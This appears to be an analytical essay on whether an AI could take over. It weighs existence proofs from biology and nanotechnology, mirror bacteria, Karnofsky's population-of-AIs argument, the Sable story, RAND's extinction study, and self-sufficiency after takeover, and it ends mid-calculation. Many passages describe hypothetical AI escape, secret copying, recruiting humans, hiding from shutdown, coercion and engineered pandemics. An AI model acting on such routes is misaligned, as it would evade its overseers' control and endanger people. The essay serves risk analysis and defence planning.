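A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA and joins amino acids in the order that the strand specifies. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all have nearly the same ribosomes, and the differences between these organisms come largely from the instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the ribosome to a universal 3D printer, though they add that it is universal only for the building blocks of life. It can't print bone or wood, but it makes proteins, some of which help to assemble bone or wood from other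 materials.

Many strains of algae double in about 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain doubles in just over two. The supplement gives a doubling time of one hour for replicators of the kind Drexler analysed, and notes that some organisms double faster.

A cell a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so ninety doublings would turn one cell into more than a billion tonnes of cells. Ninety doublings would take five to eleven weeks for ordinary algae, about a week for the fast strain, and just under four days for the hypothetical replicators.

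The seas are full of algae, but this doesn't happen, because growing algae run short of light or of nutrients such as iron, and animals eat them. The quoted doubling times are for algae with ample light and nutrients, so they show how fast a small factory can copy itself, but not that it could sustain that rate across a planet. They also show that Drexler's replicators would have only a modest advantage in speed. To be much more powerful than algae, the replicators would have to be harder to kill or able to make more useful things.

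### What evolution couldn't reach

Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to do much better than algae because evolution is a poor designer. It keeps a mutation only if the mutation spreads, and spreading is slow. They use a standard approximation for the number of generations a helpful mutation needs to spread through a whole population:

generations ≈ 2 ln(N)/s,

where N is the size of the population and s is the reproductive advantage. A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large, needs about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. It also has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. (For a population of a million they give 2,763 generations, but their formula gives 921. The larger number is what a 1% advantage would produce.)

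Evolution also has trouble with changes that help only in combination, while a human engineer can make several changes at once. If a useful structure needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five.

The giraffe has a nerve that runs from its brain to its throat by way of its chest, a detour that makes the nerve about fifteen feet long. The route was direct in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and as necks grew longer, no single small mutation could reroute it. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other.

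They explain the softness of living things similarly. The weak attractions that keep a protein folded make a small mutation more likely to produce a slightly different protein that still works, which gave evolution more working variants to act on. An engineer who can plan several changes ahead doesn't need that help and could use stronger bonds throughout.

Human engineers have certainly beaten biology at particular tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares mention aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed. But an aircraft can't lay an egg. It needs mines, refineries and factories to make another one. Algae show that a machine can copy itself from simple materials, and aircraft show that a machine can greatly outperform a living thing. It doesn't follow that one machine can do both. In logical notation, with C for "copies itself" and O for "outperforms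 biology",

∃x C(x) and ∃x O(x) do not imply ∃x (C(x) and O(x)).

The argument about evolution is meant to fill this gap by showing that the absence of the combination in nature is weak evidence that the two can't be combined. It does weaken that evidence, but how much depends on whether evolution didn't produce strong materials because it couldn't reach them or because they don't suit something that has to grow.

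### Several kinds of strength

Yudkowsky defended his account of weak proteins in a comment on titotal's *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. He wrote that a structure fails at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. Similarly, flesh tears where weak attractions hold it together, however strong its other bonds are. He accepted that this doesn't explain bone, whose individual bonds are about as strong as diamond's. He thought bone was weaker than diamond mainly because it is full of fault lines.

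The blogger bhauth replied in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that Yudkowsky was treating several different properties as one. Engineers distinguish between how hard a material is to pull apart, how hard it is to crush, and how well it survives a blow. Flawless diamond does well on the first two, but it is brittle. One commenter on titotal's post looked up figures for toughness, which measures how well a material stops cracks from growing. Ordinary diamond scored about 2 and bone 2 to 4, though bone can reach 20 in places as it cracks. Some specially structured diamond scored above 26, so carbon can beat bone on toughness too, but not as a single perfect crystal.

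Weak attractions can also hold a strong material together if there are enough of them. Suppose a fibre snaps at a force F, and n attractions, each of which fails at a force f, attach it to its neighbours. If someone pulls along the fibre and the attractions share the load equally, the material fails at about

min(F, nf).

If each attraction is a hundred times weaker than the fibre, a hundred of them make the joint as strong as the fibre. Wood, carbon fibre set in glue, and Kevlar, the material of bulletproof vests, all work roughly like this. A commenter on *Why is Flesh So Weak?*, a later forum post, observed that Kevlar gets its strength from a great many weak hydrogen bonds lined up, and that spider silk does the same with protein. According to bhauth, silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness. Yudkowsky had made an exception for "clever arrangements of mechanical advantage",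 which arguably covers these cases, but that exception is big. Evolution has made strong materials where the benefit of strength outweighed its drawbacks.

bhauth also cites tests on diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick, which broke at 230 to 410 megapascals. *Nanosystems* counts on materials that can bear more than 50,000. This looks like a serious problem for Drexler, but it's mostly an effect of size. By a textbook formula, a brittle material breaks at a stress of roughly

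σ ≈ K/√(πa),

where K is its toughness and a is the length of its worst crack. With the commenter's figure of 2 for diamond, the films' results correspond to cracks between about 8 and 24 thousandths of a millimetre long. A machine the size of a small alga is too small to contain a crack like that. If its worst flaw were a millionth of a millimetre long, the formula would give about 36,000 megapascals, though it becomes unreliable at that scale. So bhauth is right that the strength of a bond tells us little about the strength of a bone, but for the same reason the films tell us little about microscopic machines.

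Even so, the advantage of better materials may be smaller than comparisons of bonds suggest. A physicist discussing titotal's post estimated that the best carbon composite he could imagine, with diamond and graphene arranged to stop cracks, would beat bone, tooth or silk by less than a factor of ten. Yudkowsky had been comparing bonds that differ by a factor of a hundred. It is also unclear how much strength matters to a takeover. Another reader, replying to bhauth, noted that people can already make very strong materials and this hasn't given them the kind of superweapon Yudkowsky describes.

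### Chemistry in water

Another of bhauth's objections is more damaging, because it concerns whether a microscopic machine could make diamond at all. Yudkowsky had suggested that a set of enzymes for making diamond might need only three things to go right at once, which would be hard for evolution but easy for an engineer. bhauth answered that evolution has managed harder things than three simultaneous mutations, and that the real obstacle is chemical. Bone is made from ions that dissolve in water, so proteins can carry them into place, but diamond grows only from highly reactive fragments, which take extreme conditions to produce and would be hard for any enzyme to control.

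The last bond is especially hard to form. Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others. Many reactions that join carbon atoms work by briefly forming a double bond, and an atom that already has three fixed bonds has no room for one. A commenter who had expected enzymes to be able to form the last bond changed their mind after hearing this and called it "VERY hard", though they could still think of a few routes that might work. The commenter's view seems fairer than bhauth's claim that microscopic systems cannot do it. The Ottawa experiments with carbon on silicon don't settle the question, because a full-sized microscope held their molecule-sized tools in a cold vacuum.

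bhauth doubts that any rigid machine could replace the soft ones in a cell. An enzyme has to change shape to grip a molecule, and again to use the energy from one reaction to drive another. Without water inside the machine, small loose parts would stick together. A self-copying machine would therefore need flexible molecules in water to process its fuel and make its ingredients, and by then, bhauth argues, it would be an ordinary cell with some unnecessary rigid parts attached.

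Defenders of Drexler replied that parts can't clump together if strong bonds hold them in place, and that *Nanosystems* contains designs for pumps and rigid positioning arms that bhauth hadn't addressed. One suggested using water-filled channels for most of the chemistry and a few dry chambers for the rest. Another thought that everything bhauth had written was consistent with unaided humans building a diamondoid bacterium within 500 years. None of them had a working design, and bhauth hadn't shown that every design must fail.

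The sceptical case also relies on a presumption that if a cell could usefully do something, some organism already does it. Yudkowsky's argument about evolution is aimed at this presumption. bhauth allows exceptions, and has proposed a more efficient way for cells to capture carbon dioxide than the natural ones. *Why is Flesh So Weak?* began as a search for a clear case of evolution missing a better material, but found mostly trade-offs. Animals could perhaps make something like Kevlar from a fairly common natural molecule, but manufactured Kevlar gets much of its strength from being spun out of hot sulphuric acid, and it protects poorly against bites that pierce or crush. On this evidence, engineers can probably improve on living cells, but there is no general reason to expect the improvement to be enormous in every respect.

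### What an AI could do with algae

Among existing biological machines, ordinary algae are reachable in the strictest sense, since anyone can buy a culture and grow it. They therefore belong to R, the set of options an AI can reach, but the power they would give an AI, V(algae), is far below the level τ that a takeover needs. Algae that built computers might reach τ, but nobody has shown that they belong to R. The argument requires a single technology that is both in R and powerful enough to reach τ, and living cells don't prove that one exists.

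Yudkowsky uses algae to argue that an AI could repurpose them to build enough computing hardware to run on after people are gone. In his exchange with titotal's readers, someone suggested that he talk about engineered pandemics, which people find easier to believe in. He answered that a pandemic couldn't serve the same purpose in his argument, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running.

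Engineered bacteria have made human insulin for patients since the 1980s, using an inserted gene and their own ribosomes. This is the easiest kind of redirection, because insulin is a protein and ribosomes already make proteins. To build a computer, the algae would have to make many different parts, probably including some that aren't protein, put them in the right places, connect them and supply them with power. They would also have to keep doing this for many generations, even though cells that stopped doing the extra work would grow faster and tend to take over.

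Cells do build one powerful kind of computer, the brain. A participant in the forum debates suggested that an AI could grow brains in vats, with robots to feed them, and so avoid the huge supply chain behind modern chips. Brains are a better existence proof than algae for the claim that cells can make computing hardware. But human brains take years to develop, and no one knows how to load a program into one. The AI would also have to make sure the brains shared its goals, which is the same problem people have with AIs.

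An AI that started from living cells would have one advantage over an AI that started from Drexler's designs, which is that the first factory already exists. Hanson objected that the speed at which nanofactories copy themselves doesn't show how long the first one would take to build. With algae, an AI could borrow working parts that evolved over billions of years and would only have to change what the factory makes. That may be much easier than building a diamondoid machine, but the existence of algae doesn't show how long it would take. Evolution's timetable is no guide either, because evolution is an unplanned process that wasn't directed at building computers. Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a superintelligence would need little time for experiments is still a guess, even if the AI starts from a living cell.

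### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have recently argued about mirror bacteria, another small machine that nobody has built. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and left-handed ones for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against ever making mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) recommended banning research with that goal and said funders should refuse to pay for it. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been one of four lead researchers on a large US grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

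Adamala and colleagues have unusually good evidence that mirror bacteria could live, because ordinary bacteria do and, for practical purposes, chemistry works the same way in a mirror. With mirror-image food, or food that has no handedness, a mirror bacterium would function exactly like the ordinary one it was copied from. They also point out that evolution could never have produced one from existing life, since it can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that some workable designs are out of evolution's reach.

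A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because other living things might be unable to control it, even though it would be no stronger or faster than its original. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step that normally helps the immune system identify an intruder, and they didn't reliably provoke antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that drugs or other countermeasures could stop the spread.

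The evidence comes from molecules and ordinary bacteria, since there is no mirror bacterium to test. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and ask for arguments against it. One objection since then, which they had already acknowledged, is that a mirror bacterium would find less food it could use. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at some ways of infecting cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article. Paul Freemont of Imperial College London, who wasn't one of the 38 authors, praised the warning as responsible research but told journalists that people should also identify the good uses of mirror chemistry, as Portfolio's *Példátlan veszély fenyegeti a földi létet egy baktérium miatt* (2024) reported. Adamala and colleagues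 had proposed no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine.

In a policy dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for several kinds of high-risk biological research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the molecular biologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) pointed out that a footnote extends the funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms, which he called "excellent". The policy should take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). It withholds funding but doesn't make the research a crime. As of September, no government had banned mirror life by law, and scientists disagreed about whether it was too early for a ban, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The voluntary halt was still holding in May, according to Mint.

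All this shows that experts will take a machine seriously before anyone has made it, which is some answer to people who dismiss every argument from unbuilt technology as science fiction. But the scientists had less to prove than someone making a takeover argument. If p is the chance that mirror bacteria would cause a disaster of size H, and B is the benefit of making them, then it is better not to make them whenever

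pH > B.

Adamala and colleagues think B is small and H could be enormous, so even a p of 1% might be enough. In a takeover argument, a 1% chance that a technology is reachable and sufficient would show only that the chance an AI could take over is at least 1%.

They also think people can affect how reachable the technology is. In 2024 they estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They want rules that keep mirror bacteria hard to make, so that anyone who tried would face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. An AI trying to make them would face the same steps, unless people had already completed them.

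*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* doesn't mention mirror bacteria, though they might seem an obvious choice for takeover stories because they have more scientific support than diamondoid bacteria. Like a pandemic, they would fit Yudkowsky's argument poorly, because they might kill the people who run the power stations but wouldn't build any chips for the AI. They would help only an AI that could already do without people, and even that AI couldn't recall them after release. Policy writers have a more ordinary worry, that AI could help people make mirror life. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* warned in October 2026 that progress in AI and synthetic biology was bringing mirror life closer, and *The Economist* has proposed limits on AI systems that could assist with the research, as KZ24 reported.

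## Takeover with technology that already exists

Nobody has made a nanofactory, a diamondoid bacterium or a mirror bacterium, so anyone can answer an argument that relies on one by saying it may never exist. Some writers try to show that an AI could take over without such inventions. In their scenarios, the AI takes over using computers, money, robots, weapons and human helpers, and nearly all of these are of kinds that already exist or that people could clearly make. If such a scenario works, the dispute over diamond chemistry matters much less.

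### A population of remote workers

Karnofsky makes an argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AIs that work together to overthrow humanity would win if people, "for some weird reason", kept building them.

Karnofsky first summarises the usual case, in which a superintelligence of the sort the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes hacks computers across the world, manipulates people and invents weapons that overpower armies. He expects this to convince many readers, but he doesn't think the danger depends on it. The AI in his own argument is about as capable as a person and can do anything that someone working remotely from a computer could do.

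Its advantage is numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI already has enough computers to run a great many copies. Let C be the number of calculations that training takes, T the length of the training run, and r the number of calculations per second that one copy needs. The same computers can then run

N = C / (rT)

copies at once. Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, with C at 10³⁰ and r at 10¹⁴. Dividing one by the other gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. If the training run lasted a year, its computers could run some 300 million copies at once. If it lasted 100 days, the computers would have to be faster, and they could run more than a billion.

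Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies of the AI, each working for about a year. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, which come from a very wide range. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central estimates would give an even larger population, though at a later date. But if an AI reached human level after a thousandth as much training and cost the same to run, its owner could run only about 300,000 copies for a year. Needing less training would bring human-level AI sooner but make the first generation smaller.

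Karnofsky calls his figure a starting point. The AIs could earn money, rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one. He thinks they could soon number in the billions and have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. A population of 300,000 could try to grow the same way, but people would have longer to notice.

Karnofsky acknowledges that the AIs would have a harder time because people could switch off their computers, and he discusses in an appendix how the AIs might get around this. He expects people to create most of the AIs themselves for profit and use them throughout the economy, perhaps to operate robots and military drones. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. Meanwhile, they look for somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters".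 They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. From there they would gather money, allies and equipment until they could win an open conflict.

He also considers a world that keeps human-level AIs scarce. A single escaped AI could then make a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers and buy computing power that nobody else was using for AIs. Restricting the number of AIs would leave more spare hardware for one that escaped.

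The arithmetic is sound given its inputs, but it supports only the claim that there could be a huge number of capable AIs. The rest of the argument relies on judgement. Karnofsky thinks that so many AIs would "likely be able to find some way" to protect themselves from shutdown, and he compares them to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are attacking us over the internet. Such an attack would be good reason for alarm, but the attackers might not win, because they would depend on computers, cables and helpers in territory that their enemies control.

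His scenario also involves some new technology, since the AIs do research on weapons and build robot factories. But they only need to invent what a large and talented human population could invent, which is a much weaker assumption than Yudkowsky's.

### A lower bound on the AI

In his nanotechnology argument, Yudkowsky assumes a superintelligence and sets a lower bound on the technology it would have. Karnofsky instead assumes fairly ordinary tools and sets a lower bound on the AI's ability, by describing the least capable AIs that he thinks could win with those tools.

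If human-level AIs could reach τ, the level of power that takeover requires, then superintelligent ones starting from the same position could too. Karnofsky's argument does not assume that diamondoid bacteria are possible or that anything could be much cleverer than a person, so rejecting those claims does not refute it.

Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs' starting position. He assumes there are hundreds of millions of them, and in his main scenario they already work in companies and operate machinery. A superintelligence that appeared early, on one company's computers, might have few copies and hardly any robots to control. His argument doesn't show that this AI could take over. It would have to make up for the missing copies and robots with its greater intelligence. People disagree about how far intelligence can do that, and the same disagreement arises over nanotechnology.

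### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a takeover without nanotechnology, in the scenario that makes up Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they say they deliberately gave the AI no general ability to build things with atomic precision, whether with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They think a superintelligence would probably have an overwhelming technological advantage but wouldn't need one to take over.

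SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts a story that begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable has a more humanlike long-term memory than earlier AIs, and it performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. It gets copies of itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control, acquires money, and finds people to act for it, many of them without knowing what they are working for. Later it causes a pandemic with an engineered virus that gives people cancer. People turn to AIs for treatments and to robots for the work that the sick can no longer do, and in the process they build much of the industry that Sable needs.

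The virus is beyond anything people have made, so the story doesn't rely only on existing technology. But biologists already modify viruses, whereas nobody has anything like a diamondoid bacterium to start from.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one example of how people could lose. But it supports a lower bound only if Sable can recover when a step goes wrong. If Galvanic noticed the first escape and shut Sable down, there might be no second attempt. A story in which each step succeeds can't show how often an AI would recover from failure.

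The video makers AI in Context retold the story and published a list of their changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling*. They left out the parallel scaling and, for simplicity, the long-term memory. They think a risky scenario doesn't necessarily require a breakthrough in AI design, and that more capable versions of today's technology might be enough. This makes it easier to believe that someone could build Sable, but has no bearing on whether Sable's plan would work.

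### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe out, so they hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

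The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation didn't count as success. They examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate, and for each they worked out what it would take to leave nobody alive.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

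The team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000. The team judged that someone probably could design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, but that the AI would have more trouble reaching communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

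The team thought carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though it was unclear what an AI would contribute. The AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose.

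These threats could also be combined. A disease wouldn't have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors gathered, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Studying each threat separately therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with all of them.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. The fourth is necessary because the AI would still have to kill the remaining survivors after society had collapsed. If the AI lacked any of these, Vermeer writes, the attempt would fail. He adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

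### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on AI risk, objected that RAND had used the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that had gained control in this way could take as long as it liked to do whatever it wanted with the population.

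This is a good objection if RAND's study is meant as evidence about takeover, since an AI could rule people without killing them all. But the Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. The bombing came at the end of an invasion that had killed many others, and the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country that could occupy it. An AI would likewise need soldiers, robots or collaborators to enforce its orders after a surrender.

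The reply also objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. RAND looked at only three of the options that might be in R, so finding that they would fail doesn't put an upper bound on the AI's power. One reader answered that even a very intelligent AI has a limited set of tools, so a critic ought to name a fourth method. The Observatory had suggested that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire people, but it admitted that these ideas were speculative.

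RAND's hypothesis might hold even if the risk were high, because a scenario could have a substantial chance of working without being "conclusively" a threat. The most useful part of the study for estimating the probability that an AI could take over is the list of things the AI would need, since most of them also apply to takeover.

### Who runs the power stations?

A technology for takeover has to let the AI overcome people and be self-sufficient afterwards. Nanotechnology of the kind Drexler describes could allow both, because the same machines that make weapons can make power plants and chips.

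A pandemic could kill people, but it wouldn't keep an AI's infrastructure running, and the deaths would make that harder. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. This is why Yudkowsky told titotal's readers that pandemics couldn't replace nanotechnology in his argument.

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons was his worry that a story about disease would remind people of films in which the heroes defeat the virus, and that they would miss the point that the story is only a lower bound. A participant in the discussion replied that, in their experience, nanotechnology puts off more people than films mislead. That may be true, but it concerns persuasion. A separate problem is how an AI that relied on disease could keep its computers running, and the participants suggested several solutions.

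One option was to keep some people alive. The AI could control their access to a medicine they needed and make them maintain its hardware while they built it a new industrial base. This would give the AI skilled workers immediately, without advanced robots. But a small workforce might not have the range of skills needed to make new chips, and the workers would have physical access to the machines the AI depended on, so it would have to watch them closely for years.

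Another suggestion was that the AI should wait, since people are already building data centres, power supplies and robots. It could encourage this or let it happen, then attack once it no longer needed anyone. Waiting solves the problem of self-sufficiency almost by definition, but it also gives people time to discover what the AI intends, improve their defences or replace it with a different AI. One commenter thought that people would hand over control anyway in return for wealth, leisure and better medicine, and that persuading them to allow robot mines and factories would be easier and quicker than inventing nanotechnology.

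A third participant thought existing robots might be enough, because an AI would have to keep only a small part of industry going. Much of the world economy provides people with food, housing and entertainment, none of which an AI needs. Yudkowsky answered that a moderately intelligent AI could not rebuild a collapsed economy with those robots. When pressed, he said he expected a superintelligence could.

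That is a significant concession, because if a superintelligence could recover with existing robots, disease and robots together might do both of the jobs he wanted nanotechnology for. The case for takeover would then no longer depend on a replicator that hasn't been built. The superintelligence would still have to overcome people first, though, and a two-part plan has more ways to fail.

### Two robots and a solar panel

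In a separate forum debate about how little an AI would need, one participant imagined that everyone on Earth dropped dead at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots would collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each chip would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades. The robots would repair one another and build more robots from scavenged parts.

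The first participant's opponent had argued that the AI's equipment would stop working within weeks or months, because power grids would fail within days without people to run them. The first participant pointed out that his AI wasn't connected to a grid. The opponent then agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

A rough calculation shows why the chips needn't be the most urgent problem. If chips fail at random and last L years on average, the number left from an initial stock N₀ after t years is

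N = N₀e^(−t/L).

Suppose the AI collects 100 million chips that last only 10 years on average. After 50 years it would still have about 670,000, so it would have decades to learn to make new ones. The participant thought making chips would be easier than today's chip industry suggests, because companies have designed that industry to keep costs down. An AI with plenty of time could use a slow method that is much simpler to set up.

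Robots are a bigger worry than chips. Suppose each robot works for 1,000 hours before a serious breakdown. If repairing it takes 200 hours of other robots' work, maintenance takes up about a fifth of the robots' time. If it takes 2,000 hours, each robot needs more repair work than it can do before breaking down, and the AI runs out of working robots long before it runs out of chips. No one in the debate had figures for robots maintaining themselves with scavenged parts and no human help.

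The thought experiment also assumes that the AI has already defeated humanity. RAND found it very hard to see how an AI could kill everyone, and Yudkowsky objects that the attempt would destroy what the AI depends on. A few thousand survivors might not find every solar panel with a chip attached, but in the early years the AI would have only a few robots, and losing them could end its recovery. An AI that rebuilds more slowly therefore has to defeat people more completely beforehand.

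The opponent's main point was the delay. He thought takeover would eventually be possible, but that the hard part, automating enough of the economy for people to stop mattering, would take months or years rather than days or weeks. During that time an AI would depend on its developers' data centres, so measures to monitor and restrict it there would be much more likely to work. How long it would remain dependent is partly determined by how fast factories could copy themselves.

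### Defenders with the same tools

When an AI uses existing technology, its opponents have that technology too, and at first they have much more of it. Governments have armies, can cut off electricity, and may have AIs of their own. When estimating V(x), it is therefore more important to account for opponents' resistance here than for a technology that only the AI has.

Karnofsky considers this objection and accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. He thinks this answer fails if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against them. The outcome then depends on how the numbers and resources of all the AIs compare with those of people, however many companies or governments own the AIs.

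This makes cooperation among the AIs a crucial assumption. If a tenth of Karnofsky's 300 million copies rebelled, the 30 million rebels would still outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one. But 270 million equally capable AIs could be working against them, looking for security holes and watching for suspicious purchases. If nine-tenths rebelled, the numbers would be reversed, and people might not know which of the remaining AIs to trust.

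An even split may be unlikely. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one would join a rebellion, most of the others probably would too. AIs from different companies might be less alike, though similar training methods could give them similar faults. A government that relies on several unrelated systems is therefore better protected than one that relies on many copies of the same system, as long as the unrelated systems don't find a reason to cooperate.

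Loyal AIs might also prevent a takeover without preventing a disaster. A commenter on titotal's post expected that a hostile AI would have no long-term chance in a world full of well-behaved superintelligences, but might still do terrible damage before they could stop it. Releasing a disease can be much easier than protecting everyone from one, so a weaker AI may be able to kill a great many people even if it has no prospect of taking over.

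Yudkowsky and Soares suggest some ordinary defences in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to their book. Governments could require every laboratory that makes DNA to check that orders aren't for anything known to be dangerous. A large effort to improve internet security could leave AIs fewer places to hide. These measures also work against people, and nobody has to settle an argument about superintelligence before adopting them. The DNA checks would be less useful against a pathogen not already known to be dangerous.

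AIs in 2026 don't appear able to carry out a scenario like Karnofsky's or the book's. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not cause loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. In biology, chatbots added little to what novices achieved in the 2025 laboratory trial. These findings don't set an upper limit on what later systems could do, and an AI could be good at breaking into computers long before it could run a power station.

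How well defences work also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a defence stops 93% of attacks. An AI that can make ten independent attempts has a

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

chance of getting through at least once. If its operators notice the first failure and shut it down, its chance is only 7%. People often treat security on the internet as the first kind of problem, because an attacker can usually try again. A company that watches its own AI may be able to make it the second kind, provided that it recognises a failed attempt and is willing to switch off a valuable product.

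Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He observes that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, yet people can still go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. In his scenario, a few AIs cause trouble early, and people keep using the rest.

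## Self-replicating industry: estimating how fast AIs could build it

An AI depends on people until it has its own industry to supply its power, chips and robots. In a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho complained that hardly anyone works out how hard a given technology would be to build. They were answering Ajeya Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used for his population of AIs. Cotra predicted that a year or two after superhuman AIs start inventing things, they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

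Denain and Ho find it plausible that AIs would soon far surpass human experts once they could do AI research themselves. The argument also relies on the assumption that the world mainly lacks sufficiently skilled workers. But a nuclear weapon is much harder for anyone to develop than an axe, so the timing depends on the technology as well as on the AI.

They define one technology, fix assumptions about the AIs, and estimate the time or resources those AIs would need to build it. The technology might be a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. One assumption might be that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. This method addresses reachability directly because the analyst has to state the AIs' starting position, which Drexler's calculations leave out. Anyone who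 disagrees with an assumption can change it and repeat the calculation.

A superintelligence's abilities might be very uneven, so an analyst can't describe it this precisely. Epoch AI therefore suggests starting with AIs that only match top human experts. Economists already reason this way when they ask how human-level AI would affect growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), for example, weighs the case for roughly tenfold faster growth against nine counterarguments. Denain and Ho think growth figures aren't enough, because a world economy a hundred times larger might still have no nanotechnology.

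### A solar farm made of plastic film

Denain and Ho knew of only one public analysis of the kind they wanted, Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It examines how fast industry could grow if robots and AIs did all the work. Binder is a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and the series grew out of a project that Karnofsky started.

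In one part of the series, Binder looks for the power system that could copy itself fastest. He assumes abundant robot labour and decades of further engineering, but no nanotechnology. He starts from the energy payback time, the time a power system must run to produce the energy used to make it. Today's large solar farms need about a year, mostly because their makers build them to last for decades. Binder's system has to last only one year, since by then it would have copied itself many times.

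His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. Each square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make. At a sunny site, averaged over day and night, it delivers

200 W × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 W,

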